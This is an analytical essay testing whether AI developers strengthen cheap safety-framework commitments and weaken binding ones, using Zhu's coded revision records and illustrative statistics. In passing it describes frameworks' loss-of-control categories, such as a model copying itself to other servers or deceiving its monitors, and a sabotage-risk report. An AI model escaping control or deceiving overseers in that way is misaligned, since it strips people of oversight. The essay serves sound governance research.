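# Do AI developers tighten safety commitments where it is cheap and loosen them where they bind?

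## Safety frameworks and the cost-asymmetry hypothesis

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out how it will test whether its most capable models could help cause a catastrophe, and what it will do if one could. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write such a policy, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

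Developers revise their safety frameworks often. Anthropic alone issued nine versions in under three years. A revision usually strengthens some commitments and weakens others. The cost-asymmetry hypothesis is that developers strengthen the commitments that are easy to keep and weaken those that would soon constrain security, training or release.

### From threshold to safeguard

Most frameworks center on if-then commitments. If a model reaches a capability threshold, meaning a described level of dangerous ability, the developer commits to applying a safeguard, such as tighter security around the model or a filter on its answers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) says that a developer that cannot put the required safeguards in place should commit to pausing development or release until it can. Anthropic's policy contained such a promise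 until 2026 (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*).

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model shows the full sequence. The Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for each tracked risk. A "High" model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI promises to have safeguards ready before releasing it. A "Critical" model opens a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent, and OpenAI requires safeguards during its development too, whether or not the company plans a release. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI reported preliminary evidence in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. After further evaluations, it concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra did meet the threshold, which made the stronger safeguards mandatory. With the right tools and access,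 the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

The middle step, the test result, leaves more room for judgement than this suggests. In February 2026, Anthropic's policy required an "affirmative case" once a model crossed a certain threshold for automating AI research. In this written argument, the company had to identify the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had mitigated them. Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but added that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway.

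A threshold is live when the developer states in its own documents that a current or imminent model has reached it or may have. The Critical cybersecurity threshold was live by August 2026. Anthropic's research threshold was borderline in February.

### What the thresholds cover

The three most common dangers in METR's comparison are help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and automated AI research. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI sets its High threshold at meaningful assistance to novices, people with only a basic technical background, in creating a known threat. The main concern with cyberattacks is the automation of attacks on critical infrastructure. A model that does the work of expert AI researchers could speed up AI development, leaving less time to prepare safeguards for later models.

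Developers cover other risks less consistently. Some test for large-scale manipulation, such as election interference, and some have a category for loss of control, where a model escapes human direction, perhaps by copying itself to other servers or deceiving the people who monitor it. In December 2025 Google DeepMind was the only one of the five developers considered here with a separate manipulation domain. It also covered loss of control, under the name misalignment, as did xAI. Meta's framework covered only cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks.

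### Where a commitment can cost something

A promise to test a model or publish a summary takes staff time. The large costs arise at three other points.

One commitment is to secure the model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model. Anyone who steals them has the model and can remove its safeguards. Developers have commercial reasons to guard their weights anyway, so a promise of ordinary security adds little. A promise to protect them against a capable state adds more, because that protection slows down everyday research. In October 2024 Anthropic described the controls it was planning for its next security level. Access to the weights would need approval from more than one person, staff computers would run only authorised software, and specialists would regularly sweep the premises for surveillance devices.

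The second point is training, where a developer that halts a run leaves expensive chips idle while its competitors continue. The third is release, where a delay costs revenue and strict filters can turn away legitimate customers.

By METR's tally, eleven of the twelve frameworks covered weight security in December 2025, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. All twelve contained something on accountability and on updating the policy, which are cheap by comparison. However, the counts do not line up with cost as neatly as the hypothesis would predict. All twelve also committed developers to safeguards on deployed models, which can be expensive, and only seven addressed how to draw out a model's full abilities during testing, which costs far less than a halt.

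The wording of a commitment matters at least as much as whether it exists. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when discussing pauses, so a developer can keep the commitment without ever pausing. Security commitments tend to be more exact. When the researchers combined the best score any company achieved on each criterion, the result was 74% for security measures and 40% for safeguards against misuse. They suggest that security teams can borrow established protocols, while AI deployment has no equivalent yet.

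### The versions

The dates in the table come from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which assembled every public version of the twelve frameworks that Zhu could retrieve, up to July 2026. Google DeepMind's own pages give the same dates, as do Anthropic's up to version 3.3.

| Developer | Framework | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 1.0 (19 Sep 2023), 2.0 (15 Oct 2024), 2.1 (31 Mar 2025), 2.2 (14 May 2025), 3.0 (24 Feb 2026), 3.1 (2 Apr 2026), 3.2 (29 Apr 2026), 3.3 (26 May 2026), 3.4 (8 Jul 2026) |
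| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Beta (18 Dec 2023), 2 (15 Apr 2025) |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 1.0 (17 May 2024), 2.0 (4 Feb 2025), 3.0 (22 Sep 2025), 3.1 (17 Apr 2026) |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, from version 2 the Advanced AI Scaling Framework | 1.1 (3 Feb 2025), 2 (7 Apr 2026) |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, from December 2025 the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | Drafts (10 and 20 Feb 2025), first full version (20 Aug 2025), revisions (30 Dec 2025 and 30 Jun 2026) |

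OpenAI's row may soon need another entry. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its framework, but OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no new version between 7 October and 9 November.

The table also understates how often the texts change. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer replaced the file but kept the old version label, seven of them at these five companies. Most of the edits were trivial. Developers can also move commitments into a companion document, such as the compliance framework Anthropic first issued in December 2025. A reader who compares only the numbered versions will mistake some of these moves for deletions.

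### Two claims that can fail separately

The first half of the hypothesis concerns tightenings, which are changes that add a commitment or make an existing one stronger, broader or earlier to apply. It holds that tightenings cluster where the incremental cost is low. Incremental cost is the added cost of keeping the commitment, compared with what the developer would have done anyway. Because the hypothesis describes a tendency, one expensive tightening would not refute it, but a steady supply from several developers would. A tightening would be expensive if, for example, a developer promised a security standard it did not yet meet, or set stricter release conditions while holding a finished model to which they applied.

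The cost-asymmetry hypothesis is true only if developers tighten cheap commitments at a higher rate than costly ones. Raw totals of tightenings can't show this, because if nine out of ten commitments in a framework are cheap, about nine out of ten tightenings will involve cheap commitments even if the developer ignores cost.

The other half of the hypothesis is that loosenings cluster on binding commitments, meaning those that would change what the developer does within a stated period such as twelve months. A loosening weakens or removes a commitment, or moves it into a non-binding text. This half would be less plausible if developers loosened promises about remote thresholds just as often as promises about thresholds they had reached or were close to reaching, or if they generally kept binding commitments and accepted the constraints.

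Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* on 30 November that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This restraint is expensive, but it bears on the hypothesis only indirectly, because a company can pause without having committed to do so and can resume without revising any commitment.

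Either half of the hypothesis can be true without the other. A developer might add many promises that are easy to keep and still honour the few that constrain it, which would make the first claim true and the second false. But the same promise can also support both claims at different times. A promise about a distant threshold requires almost nothing of a developer at first, but may constrain it heavily years later, when a model reaches that threshold. If the developer then weakens the promise, what began as an easy tightening ends as the loosening of a binding commitment.

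### Who has argued it, and who has tested it

Versions of the hypothesis have circulated for some time, mostly as criticism of Anthropic. The closest is in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the company's 2026 rewrite. Mowshowitz writes that many observers now expect some effort from Anthropic, "but nothing that would much interfere with business plans". This expectation comes from people who follow one company, but it is very nearly the same as the hypothesis.

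Other critics focus on loosening. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* treats changing the rules as a failure that current laws cannot address. Anthropic promised in 2023 to define "warning sign evaluations" before training models at a higher risk level. An earlier essay, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, complains that the later policy kept general thresholds but left out the detailed evaluations. A company spokesperson disputed that the policy can change at any time, pointing to a defined update process that includes board approval.

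Stelling and colleagues approach the question as researchers and are more careful. They find that a company behind the frontier has the best score on 16 of their 65 criteria, and suggest that one possible reason is that such companies face less pressure to carry out what they write. If so, ambitious documents would be easier for them to publish. This is similar to the claim that developers tighten commitments where doing so is easy, but it compares different companies, while the hypothesis is about revisions by the same company. On loosening, they note that outsiders can hardly tell a weakened commitment from a sensible correction when the developer gives no reasons, and that this matters most when the change comes close to a high-stakes release. They don't settle whether the changes they examined were weakened commitments or corrections.

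Nobody has tested the hypothesis directly. Zhu comes closest, with 710 commitment records coded by the direction in which each commitment changed. The records don't include what a commitment cost or how close a model was to the threshold, and the hypothesis depends on both.

### Why the answer matters

Outsiders judge frameworks largely by what they contain. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on 65 criteria. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. They say they assess whether a commitment is present, not its quality. Regulators also have an interest in the frameworks, since laws in California and the European Union now refer to them.

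If the hypothesis holds, counting added commitments overstates how much a framework restrains its developer. A framework might have forty commitments, four of which would affect the developer's plans in the coming year. If a revision adds ten that describe what the company already does and drops two of the four, the total rises to forty-eight, but the number that restrain the developer falls from four to two. Zhu counted 173 new commitments across twelve revisions by seven developers, but without a measure of how much each one restrains its developer, that count could reflect a great deal of additional restraint or hardly any.

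One of the people who developed the idea of these frameworks with METR in 2023 explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that they were meant as "forcing functions". If a company has declared a model unsafe to train without certain protections, it will, with luck, try very hard to build them. The paper adds that this doesn't require ironclad promises, only some embarrassment at falling short. Loosening a commitment just before it binds would remove that embarrassment when the work is most urgent. Even so, a commitment that stood for two years before the company weakened it may have led the company to build a good part of the safeguards in that time, which a count of revisions would miss.

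## How cost and bindingness can be coded

Developers rarely publish what a commitment costs them or how close it is to binding. A coder, a researcher who sorts commitments by fixed rules, has to infer these from older policies, the law and system cards (the reports that developers issue with new models).

### Incremental cost as a formula

The incremental cost K of a commitment over a given period is

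K = p × (C − B)

Here p is the chance that the commitment's trigger occurs within the period. C is what the developer would then have to spend or forgo to keep the commitment, and B is what it would spend or forgo without the commitment. Revenue lost to a delay counts the same as money spent. If the developer would do more than the commitment requires even without it, C − B is zero.

The table uses invented figures. In each row, a developer promises to implement a $50 million safeguard once a model reaches a threshold, and the period is twelve months.

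| Situation | p | C | B | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near threshold, mostly new safeguard | 0.5 | $50m | $10m | $20m |
| Distant threshold | 0.02 | $50m | $10m | $0.8m |
| Existing practice | 0.5 | $50m | $49m | $0.5m |
| Escape clause | 0.5 | $10.2m | $10m | $0.1m |

A promise with a distant threshold is cheap because the developer probably won't have to act on it this year. If the promise covers an existing practice, the developer already pays for nearly all of the safeguard. If an escape clause lets executives waive the safeguard, the developer can keep the promise by spending the $10 million it had planned, plus $200,000 to document the waiver.

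These promises are all cheap on the day of publication, but their later costs can differ. As models improve, the cost of the promise with the distant threshold can rise from $0.8 million to $20 million without any change in its text. The promise with the escape clause stays cheap even after a model reaches the threshold, so the developer has no need to revise it. A company that puts escape clauses in all its promises might therefore never loosen a binding commitment, and in a naive count its record would be evidence against the hypothesis.

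It is better to record p and C − B separately, because K alone does not identify binding commitments. A 1% chance of a $2 billion cost also gives a K of $20 million, but there is a 99% chance that the developer would do nothing differently that year. One workable rule is to call a commitment binding if p is at least one half and C − B is large enough to change a decision about security, training or release. Both cut-offs are arbitrary, so the coder should fix them in advance, then repeat the count with different cut-offs or a different period, such as twenty-four months.

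### Evidence available to outsiders

System cards are the best public evidence for p. In them, developers sometimes state that they will treat a model as having reached a threshold. According to the system card for *ChatGPT agent*, a product launched in 2025, OpenAI applied its High safeguards for biology without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

Anthropic's difficulty in ruling out a threshold for Claude Opus 4.6 also affects p. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which lifearchitect (2026) quotes in *The Memo*, explains that the model had saturated most of the automated tests of AI research ability, so they no longer provided useful evidence against a higher level of autonomy. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that Anthropic then based its judgement of the model's abilities mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey is weak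 evidence that a threshold is distant, so a coder should set p higher than if the model had failed a test it could have passed.

Europe may eventually provide something close to a direct estimate. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that developers can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, and they may give a range or a probability distribution. But the methods are immature. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a taskforce of signatories was still considering how to make such forecasts at its third meeting.

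To code B, one needs to know what the developer was doing before it made the promise. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) collects passages from companies' public documents that match each safety and security measure in a draft of the European code. If a company described a practice in those documents and promised it in a later framework, the promise probably added little. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* is similarly useful because the company wrote that it was already implementing safeguards against biological misuse. But Stelling and colleagues warn in their scoring study that documented commitments may not reflect actual practice. A system card that describes a safeguard in use on a particular model is therefore better evidence for B than an earlier policy that promises one.

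B also includes whatever the law requires. Promising to do what is already compulsory costs the developer almost nothing extra, even if the activity is expensive.

Evidence for C is the scarcest. The most useful figures would be the extra computing power a safeguard uses, the length of the delays it causes and the number of customers it drives away. OpenAI has measured some of the costs of monitoring its own agents, but lost customers are very hard to count from outside. Delays are easier to find. In its safety roadmap, Anthropic moved the target date for the first phase of some security research from 15 May to 30 September 2026, saying it wanted to put the resources into a broader security goal first. The delay shows that the two projects competed for the same resources, but not how much either one cost.

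Wording also affects C. Zhu ranks "must" and "will" above "aim to", and "aim to" above "may". This ranking measures how firmly a developer is committed, but not what the commitment requires. For example, "We will consider a pause" uses a high-ranking verb, but a developer can satisfy it by discussing a pause in a meeting.

The coder should also record who can waive a rule. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy allowed the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, to approve interim measures if the company could not implement the required safeguards at once. These measures had to be faster or simpler to put in place but give the same level of assurance, so this waiver lowers C less than an unconditional one would. The coder will have to leave this field blank for many frameworks, because Stelling and colleagues found it unclear who makes the final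 decision or has a veto.

### An invented example

Suppose a coder has gone through several revisions and found twenty changes, twelve loosenings and eight tightenings. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Binding | Not binding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosenings | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Tightenings | 2 | 6 | 8 |

The ratio of binding to non-binding commitments is 3 to 1 among the loosenings and 1 to 3 among the tightenings. Dividing 3 by 1/3 gives an odds ratio of 9, where 1 would mean that direction and bindingness are unrelated.

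Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a table at least this uneven. It keeps the totals fixed at twenty changes, of which eleven are binding and twelve are loosenings. There are 125,970 ways to choose which twelve changes are the loosenings, and 8,160 of them give a table at least as improbable as this one, in either direction. The p-value (unrelated to the p in the cost formula) is therefore about 0.065, just above the conventional cut-off of 0.05. With twenty changes, even a ninefold difference in odds is only suggestive.

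It is also fragile. If a second coder decides that two of the nine binding loosenings would not have constrained the developer, the top row becomes 7 and 5, the odds ratio falls by more than half to 4.2, and the p-value rises to about 0.20. The evidence above often can't resolve disagreements about whether a promise would constrain a developer.

A coder can build the same table with high and low K instead of binding and not binding, which tests the claim about cheap tightenings more directly. Neither version can show whether a given loosening was a retreat or a correction.

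### Microsoft's review interval

Microsoft is one of the twelve companies with a published framework. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) committed the company to an explicit discussion every six months of how the framework might need to improve. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) commits it to one at least every twelve months. Both versions use "will", but this is a loosening because the discussion can now happen half as often.

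The trigger is the calendar, so p equals 1. C under the old text is the cost of two discussions a year. The coder can use the law to estimate B. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires large frontier developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. The European code sets a similar interval of twelve months from a model's release, or sooner if the developer has reason to think its framework has become inadequate. Microsoft would presumably hold one discussion a year anyway, so K is the cost of one more.

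That is a trivial sum for Microsoft. The extra discussion might have led to an expensive new rule, but the commitment did not require any particular outcome. Under the rule proposed above, the change loosened a commitment that was not binding, so it counts against the hypothesis. The result doesn't depend on the legal baseline either. If the coder assumes that Microsoft would have held no discussions without its promise, K rises to the cost of two discussions, but the code stays the same.

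Microsoft described the change in its changelog as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". This explains where the figure of twelve months came from, but Microsoft did not need to change anything to comply, because a firm that reviews its framework every six months already satisfies a duty to review it every year.

The same revision contains a loosening that is harder to code. Microsoft had promised to repeat its "deeper capability assessment", a full test for dangerous abilities, at least every six months after the first one. It now repeats the assessment only when a deployed model's risk profile changes materially, though it still runs a cheaper screening test every six months. The deeper assessment can involve adversarial testing, fine-tuning the model to bring out its full abilities and hiring outside evaluators, so it costs far more than a discussion. But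 only models that show frontier capabilities in the screening need it, and Microsoft doesn't say in either version of the framework whether it had such a model. Whether the commitment was binding should therefore be coded as "unknown" unless a system card settles the point.

Microsoft also made two changes that fit the claim that developers tighten safety commitments where doing so demands little of them. It promised to publish material revisions within 30 days, which California already requires of large developers. It also added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the abilities it tracks, but it has not yet set a threshold for either, so no test result for them can oblige it to act.

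### Where the coding can go wrong

The most tempting error is to infer bindingness from the revision itself. A coder who sees that a company dropped a promise may assume that the promise had become inconvenient and mark it as binding, which would confirm the hypothesis whatever the facts were. To prevent this, whoever estimates the cost should not know the direction of the change. One colleague can prepare a file with the two wordings in random order and without dates, together with documents from before the revision. The cost coder then estimates how much more the stricter wording would require of the company, and another person separately records which wording came first. The file should also include unchanged commitments, so that the coder can't assume that every entry was revised. Zhu's blind re-coding hid the earlier codes but still showed coders which text was older, so it does not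 prevent this error. Even the stricter procedure is imperfect, because anyone who follows the field will recognise the best-known passages.

Hindsight can also bias the coding. A coder who knows that OpenAI later applied its High safeguards for biology will be inclined to code that threshold as already binding on 15 April 2025, when the company rewrote its framework. OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* (2025), published that February, rated the model Medium in all four risk categories. OpenAI then found that o3 and o4-mini, the first models it launched under the new version, did not reach High in any category. In June, the company said it expected coming models to reach High in biology, as Jackson (2025) reported in *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons*. It began to apply the High safeguards with ChatGPT agent.

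The remedy is a cut-off date, so that only documents published before the revision count towards p. The coder should read these documents in full, because one that rates a model Medium may also warn that the next model may be High. A strict cut-off will miss some commitments that developers could already see were about to bind, because companies know about their unfinished models months before the public does. A second coding that also admits documents from the three months after the revision would show how much this matters. It should be reported alongside the strict result, not instead of it.

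The number of changes depends on how finely the coder divides the text. Suppose that one of the nine binding loosenings in the invented example removed a safeguard with three parts. If the coder enters each part separately, the table has eleven binding loosenings. The odds ratio rises from 9 to 11 and the p-value drops from 0.065 to 0.026, which many readers would call significant, although the companies did nothing different. The coder should choose the unit before starting, for example by treating everything with the same trigger and the same required response as one commitment. Reporting a coarser count also helps. When Zhu grouped 392 changes by document section, 170 units remained.

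Some changes tighten a commitment in one respect and loosen it in another. A developer might extend a rule to more models while making it easier to satisfy. Zhu codes these changes as weakened and flags them as mixed, which applies to 54 of the 306 changes to existing commitments. That convention is reasonable for a study of what readers can see, but here it would add to the count of loosenings by definition. If two of the nine binding loosenings in the example were mixed, the odds ratio would be 9 under Zhu's rule, 7 if the mixed changes were excluded and 3.5 if they counted as tightenings. Where the two parts of a change have separate triggers or costs, the coder can enter them as two changes. Otherwise, the coder should report all three odds ratios.

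A list of changes also leaves out the binding commitments that a developer kept. For example, OpenAI followed a demanding rule when it applied its High safeguards to ChatGPT agent, but a changelog would not record that. The coder needs these cases to calculate the rate of loosening. Suppose the frameworks in the invented example had 120 commitments between them before the revisions. If 30 were binding, developers loosened 9 of those 30, or 30%, and only 3 of the other 90, about 3%. If 90 were binding, they loosened 9 of those 90 and 3 of the other 30, or 10% of each group. The claim about loosenings would then fail, even though three-quarters of the loosenings would still involve binding commitments. The coder therefore has to start from every commitment in the older version, including those that did not change.

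Finally, Fisher's test assumes that the twenty changes are independent. They are not, because the same people write a whole revision at once, often with one aim, such as making the policy more flexible. If all nine binding loosenings came from one document, they would be closer to one decision than to nine. It is safer to compare loosenings with tightenings within each developer's revisions, then count the developers whose loosenings are more often binding than their tightenings.

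This leaves very few observations. Zhu found only seven developers with at least two numbered or dated versions. If each developer's direction were a coin toss, all seven would go the same way about 1.6% of the time, but a split of six to one or more lopsided would occur 12.5% of the time. One clear exception would therefore make the result statistically insignificant. With only the five developers that have revised most prominently, even a unanimous result would give a p-value of 0.0625. The analysis has to rely largely on the details of individual revisions: what the developer knew about its next model, what it had already built, and what reason it gave.

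## What a count of 710 commitment records shows

Zhu found that when developers changed an existing safety commitment, they weakened it, removed it or moved it to another text in 230 of 306 cases (75%). But that figure leaves out the 173 commitments that developers added. If those additions count as tightenings, there are about as many tightenings as loosenings.

### How the records came about

Zhu collected 43 framework texts from twelve developers, along with nine companion documents and whatever each developer had published about its revisions. Five developers had issued only one labelled version. The other seven had nineteen pairs of consecutive versions in total, and Zhu traced the commitments through twelve of these pairs.

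For each commitment in the older text, the coder looks for a passage on the same subject in the newer text and codes the commitment as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated. A relocated commitment survives only in a companion document or a non-binding recommendation. Anything in the newer text without a predecessor is an addition. A change counts only if it is material, that is, if it alters the commitment's scope, its trigger, who has to act, how firm the obligation is, what the developer discloses or what follows from a result. Microsoft's longer review interval is one of the weakened commitments.

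Of the seven pairs that Zhu left out, six are updates by Anthropic and one is Google DeepMind's first revision. Anthropic published a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit, for five of its six. Zhu was mainly interested in changes that developers don't disclose, so there was good reason to skip these pairs, but omitting them leaves a gap in the evidence on whether developers tightened or loosened their commitments. Zhu did trace one of the omitted pairs as a check, Anthropic's update from version 3.0 to 3.1, which retained 56 commitments, weakened four and added one.

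A Claude model first coded all 710 records. Zhu then checked 244 of them individually, had the model repeat the coding three times, and re-examined the 249 records where any repeat run disagreed with the existing codes. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty. Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Both models scored 0.92 against Zhu's codes on whether a commitment had been kept, strengthened or weakened. They scored about 0.6 on whether the developer had announced the change, which is below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

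The corrections also changed the results on direction less than those on disclosure. Re-examining the disputed records lowered the share of loosenings only from 77% to 75%, but it cut the share of changes that developers had not mentioned at all from 53% to 30%. The evidence on direction is therefore much more reliable than the evidence on disclosure, though still not exact. In the sample of fifty, the other two models' codes gave loosening shares of 77% and 78%, while Zhu's gave 85%.

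Zhu acknowledges that no other human coded the data. All the models belong to one family made by Anthropic, whose own policy accounts for 103 of the 230 loosenings. Models from the same family could make the same errors, so they could agree on a wrong code.

### The choice of denominator

The table adds up Zhu's counts by developer. "Loosened" covers commitments that the developer weakened, removed or relocated. The last three columns divide the same number of loosenings by three different totals. Zhu's tables differ by one record, so some figures are approximate.

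| Developer | Old commitments | Loosened | Strengthened | Added | Loosened, as % of changed old commitments | Loosened, as % of all changes | Loosened, as % of old commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 142 | 103 | 14 | 48 | 88 | 62 | 73 |
| OpenAI | 41 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 94 | 71 | 73 |
| Google DeepMind | 72 | 23 | 17 | 19 | 58 | 39 | 32 |
| Meta | 49 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 46 | 14 | 22 |
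| Microsoft | 40 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 69 | 43 | 23 |
| Naver | 17 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 73 | 46 | 65 |
| xAI | 175 | 43 | 23 | 22 | 65 | 49 | 25 |
| All | 536 | 230 | 77 | 173 | 75 | 48 | 43 |

Zhu found that 75% of developers' changes to existing commitments loosened them (95% interval 70% to 80%). Loosenings are the majority in nine of the twelve pairs, and their share reaches 93% in Anthropic's version 3.0 and 94% in OpenAI's rewrite. The three exceptions are Google DeepMind's version 3.1 (38%), Meta's second version (46%) and xAI's revision of December 2025, which changed only four existing commitments. The overall share stays between 67% and 78% when any one developer is left out.

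The 75% figure excludes additions because they have no earlier version to be compared with. But additions are the most common way of tightening a framework, so they have to count when comparing the total numbers of loosenings and tightenings. Including them gives about 250 tightenings and 230 loosenings, which lowers the share of loosenings to 48%. Six of the seven developers mostly loosened the existing commitments that they changed, but with additions included, only Anthropic and OpenAI loosened more than they tightened.

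However, the balance depends heavily on Meta, which made 57 of the 173 additions in a single revision. Without Meta, loosenings are 55% of all changes. Some of the additions also commit developers to little, because Zhu's definition of a commitment includes statements that a developer "may" do something. Replacing one procedure with an equally demanding one can also count as both a loosening and an addition.

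The 54 mixed changes have the opposite effect, raising the share of loosenings, because Zhu counts them all as loosenings. If they counted as tightenings, loosenings would make up 58% of the changes to existing commitments and 37% of all changes. The share of loosenings can therefore be anything from 37% to 75%, depending on which changes are included and how the mixed ones are counted, even if everyone agrees on what the texts contain.

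The last column of the table is the most useful for testing the cost-asymmetry hypothesis because it gives a rate. Developers loosened 43% of their old commitments, strengthened 14% and left the other 43% materially unchanged. (A commitment that was revised several times counts once for each revision, which is why xAI has so many.) If developers single out binding commitments for loosening, they should have loosened well over 43% of those. Suppose 60 of the 536 were binding. At the average rate, developers would have loosened about 26 of them, so finding 30 loosened would be unremarkable, but finding 50 would be strong evidence for the hypothesis.

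But developers varied widely around this average. Anthropic and OpenAI each loosened 73% of their old commitments, and Anthropic's version 3.0 loosened 56 out of 69, or 81%. When a company rewrites its framework this thoroughly, most binding commitments will end up looser whether or not anybody singled them out. A loosened binding commitment at these two companies is therefore weak evidence that it was singled out. It would be stronger evidence at Meta or xAI, where loosening was the exception.

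The interval of 70% to 80% is also too narrow, because it treats the changes as independent when they come from only twelve revisions. If each developer gets equal weight, so that the big rewrites don't dominate, loosenings average about 70% of changes to existing commitments and 46% of all changes. Neither result therefore depends on the big rewrites.

The timing of changes gives the hypothesis little support. Loosenings made up 78% of changes to existing commitments in revisions before 1 January 2026 and 72% afterwards. When additions are also counted, the share of loosenings fell from roughly 58% to 41%. Under the hypothesis, one might expect a rise, because models have come closer to the thresholds over the years and more commitments should have been binding in 2026 than before. This is a weak test, however, because different developers revised their frameworks in the two periods and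 Meta's many additions all fall in the later one.

### What the developers announced

For eight of the twelve pairs, the developer published some account of its revision, such as a changelog or a blog post. The other four pairs are all xAI's, and xAI published nothing about them. Zhu codes a change as announced if someone who read only the account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. If the account names the commitment or its general class but leaves out the direction, the change is coded as partly announced. Microsoft's note about "adjusting the update cadence" is in this group because it doesn't reveal that the reviews became less frequent.

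| Change | Announced | Partly announced | Not announced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosened | 57 (30%) | 69 (37%) | 61 (33%) | 187 |
| Strengthened | 26 (48%) | 12 (22%) | 16 (30%) | 54 |
| Added | 57 (38%) | 53 (35%) | 41 (27%) | 151 |

Zhu's strict measure counts a partly announced change as silent. On that measure, developers failed to identify 70% of loosenings and 52% of strengthenings, a difference that chance alone would produce about 2% of the time if the changes were independent. The lenient measure counts only changes that the developer's account doesn't mention at all, which gives 33% and 30%, a gap well within what chance would produce. Developers were about equally likely to leave out either kind of change entirely, but they more often mentioned the subject of a loosening without making clear that the commitment had been loosened.

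The coders also agreed least on this distinction. The within-pair comparison is somewhat more reassuring, since on the strict measure loosenings were silent more often than strengthenings were in every pair except Anthropic's first revision, or seven of the eight. But if each pair were a coin toss, a split at least as lopsided as seven to one would occur 7% of the time, and several pairs contain very few strengthenings, including OpenAI's, which has two.

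Zhu draws no conclusion about intent, and a vague changelog is not evidence that a commitment was burdensome. Someone who relied on the developers' accounts of these eight revisions would find 140 clearly announced changes, of which 41% are loosenings. In the framework texts, loosenings are 48% of the 392 changes. A test of the hypothesis has to start from the frameworks, because the changelogs understate the share of loosenings.

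### Subject is not cost

Each record belongs to one of nine categories. The table gives the number of material changes in each category and, where the developer published an account, the share that was silent on the strict measure.

| Category | Material changes | Silent (strict) |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 86 | 78% |
| Triggers and thresholds | 69 | 60% |
| Safeguards on deployed models and other mitigations | 69 | 71% |
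| Evaluation methods | 65 | 72% |
| Consequences of a test result | 60 | 53% |
| Disclosure | 47 | 69% |
| Security | 34 | 55% |
| Scope of evaluation | 30 | 46% |
| Third-party involvement | 20 | 59% |

The next step would be to compare the direction of change in security and consequences, where commitments can be burdensome, with the direction in governance and disclosure, where they tend to be easy to keep. Zhu reports how often changes in each category were silent, but not how many loosened a commitment. The coding sheet released with the paper records both category and direction, so the comparison needs no new coding.

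At least 59% of the loosenings fall outside security and consequences, the two categories that contain promises to protect the weights or to halt. Those categories account for 94 changes between them, so even if all 94 were loosenings, the other 136 of the 230 loosenings would concern something else. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because the rate of loosening could still be higher in those two categories than elsewhere. If thresholds and mitigations are also counted as subjects where commitments bind, the four categories total 232 changes, which could include all 230 loosenings.

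Developers were also more open about changes to security and consequences than about changes to governance, which would be surprising if they were mainly trying to hide the loosening of demanding commitments. The numbers in each category are small, though, and Zhu tests none of these differences.

The records don't include how demanding each commitment is, and even a full breakdown would be only a rough guide to that. A security commitment is easy to keep if the company already meets it, and a governance rule is demanding if it lets someone delay a release. Each record also counts once, however much is at stake, so Microsoft's decision to hold one fewer discussion a year has the same weight as Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause.

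Zhu lists the commitments that developers kept. A researcher would need that list to compare how often developers loosened binding and non-binding commitments.

### Scores at a single moment

Stelling and colleagues instead measured how much each framework contained when they read it. They took their 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. They scored each framework on every criterion, from 0% if the framework did not mention it to 100% if it met the highest standard, and weighted the scores by importance. One researcher scored governance, another scored the rest, and two more then reviewed the results. The team read only the frameworks, not system cards, so a company gets no credit for good practice that it has not promised to continue.

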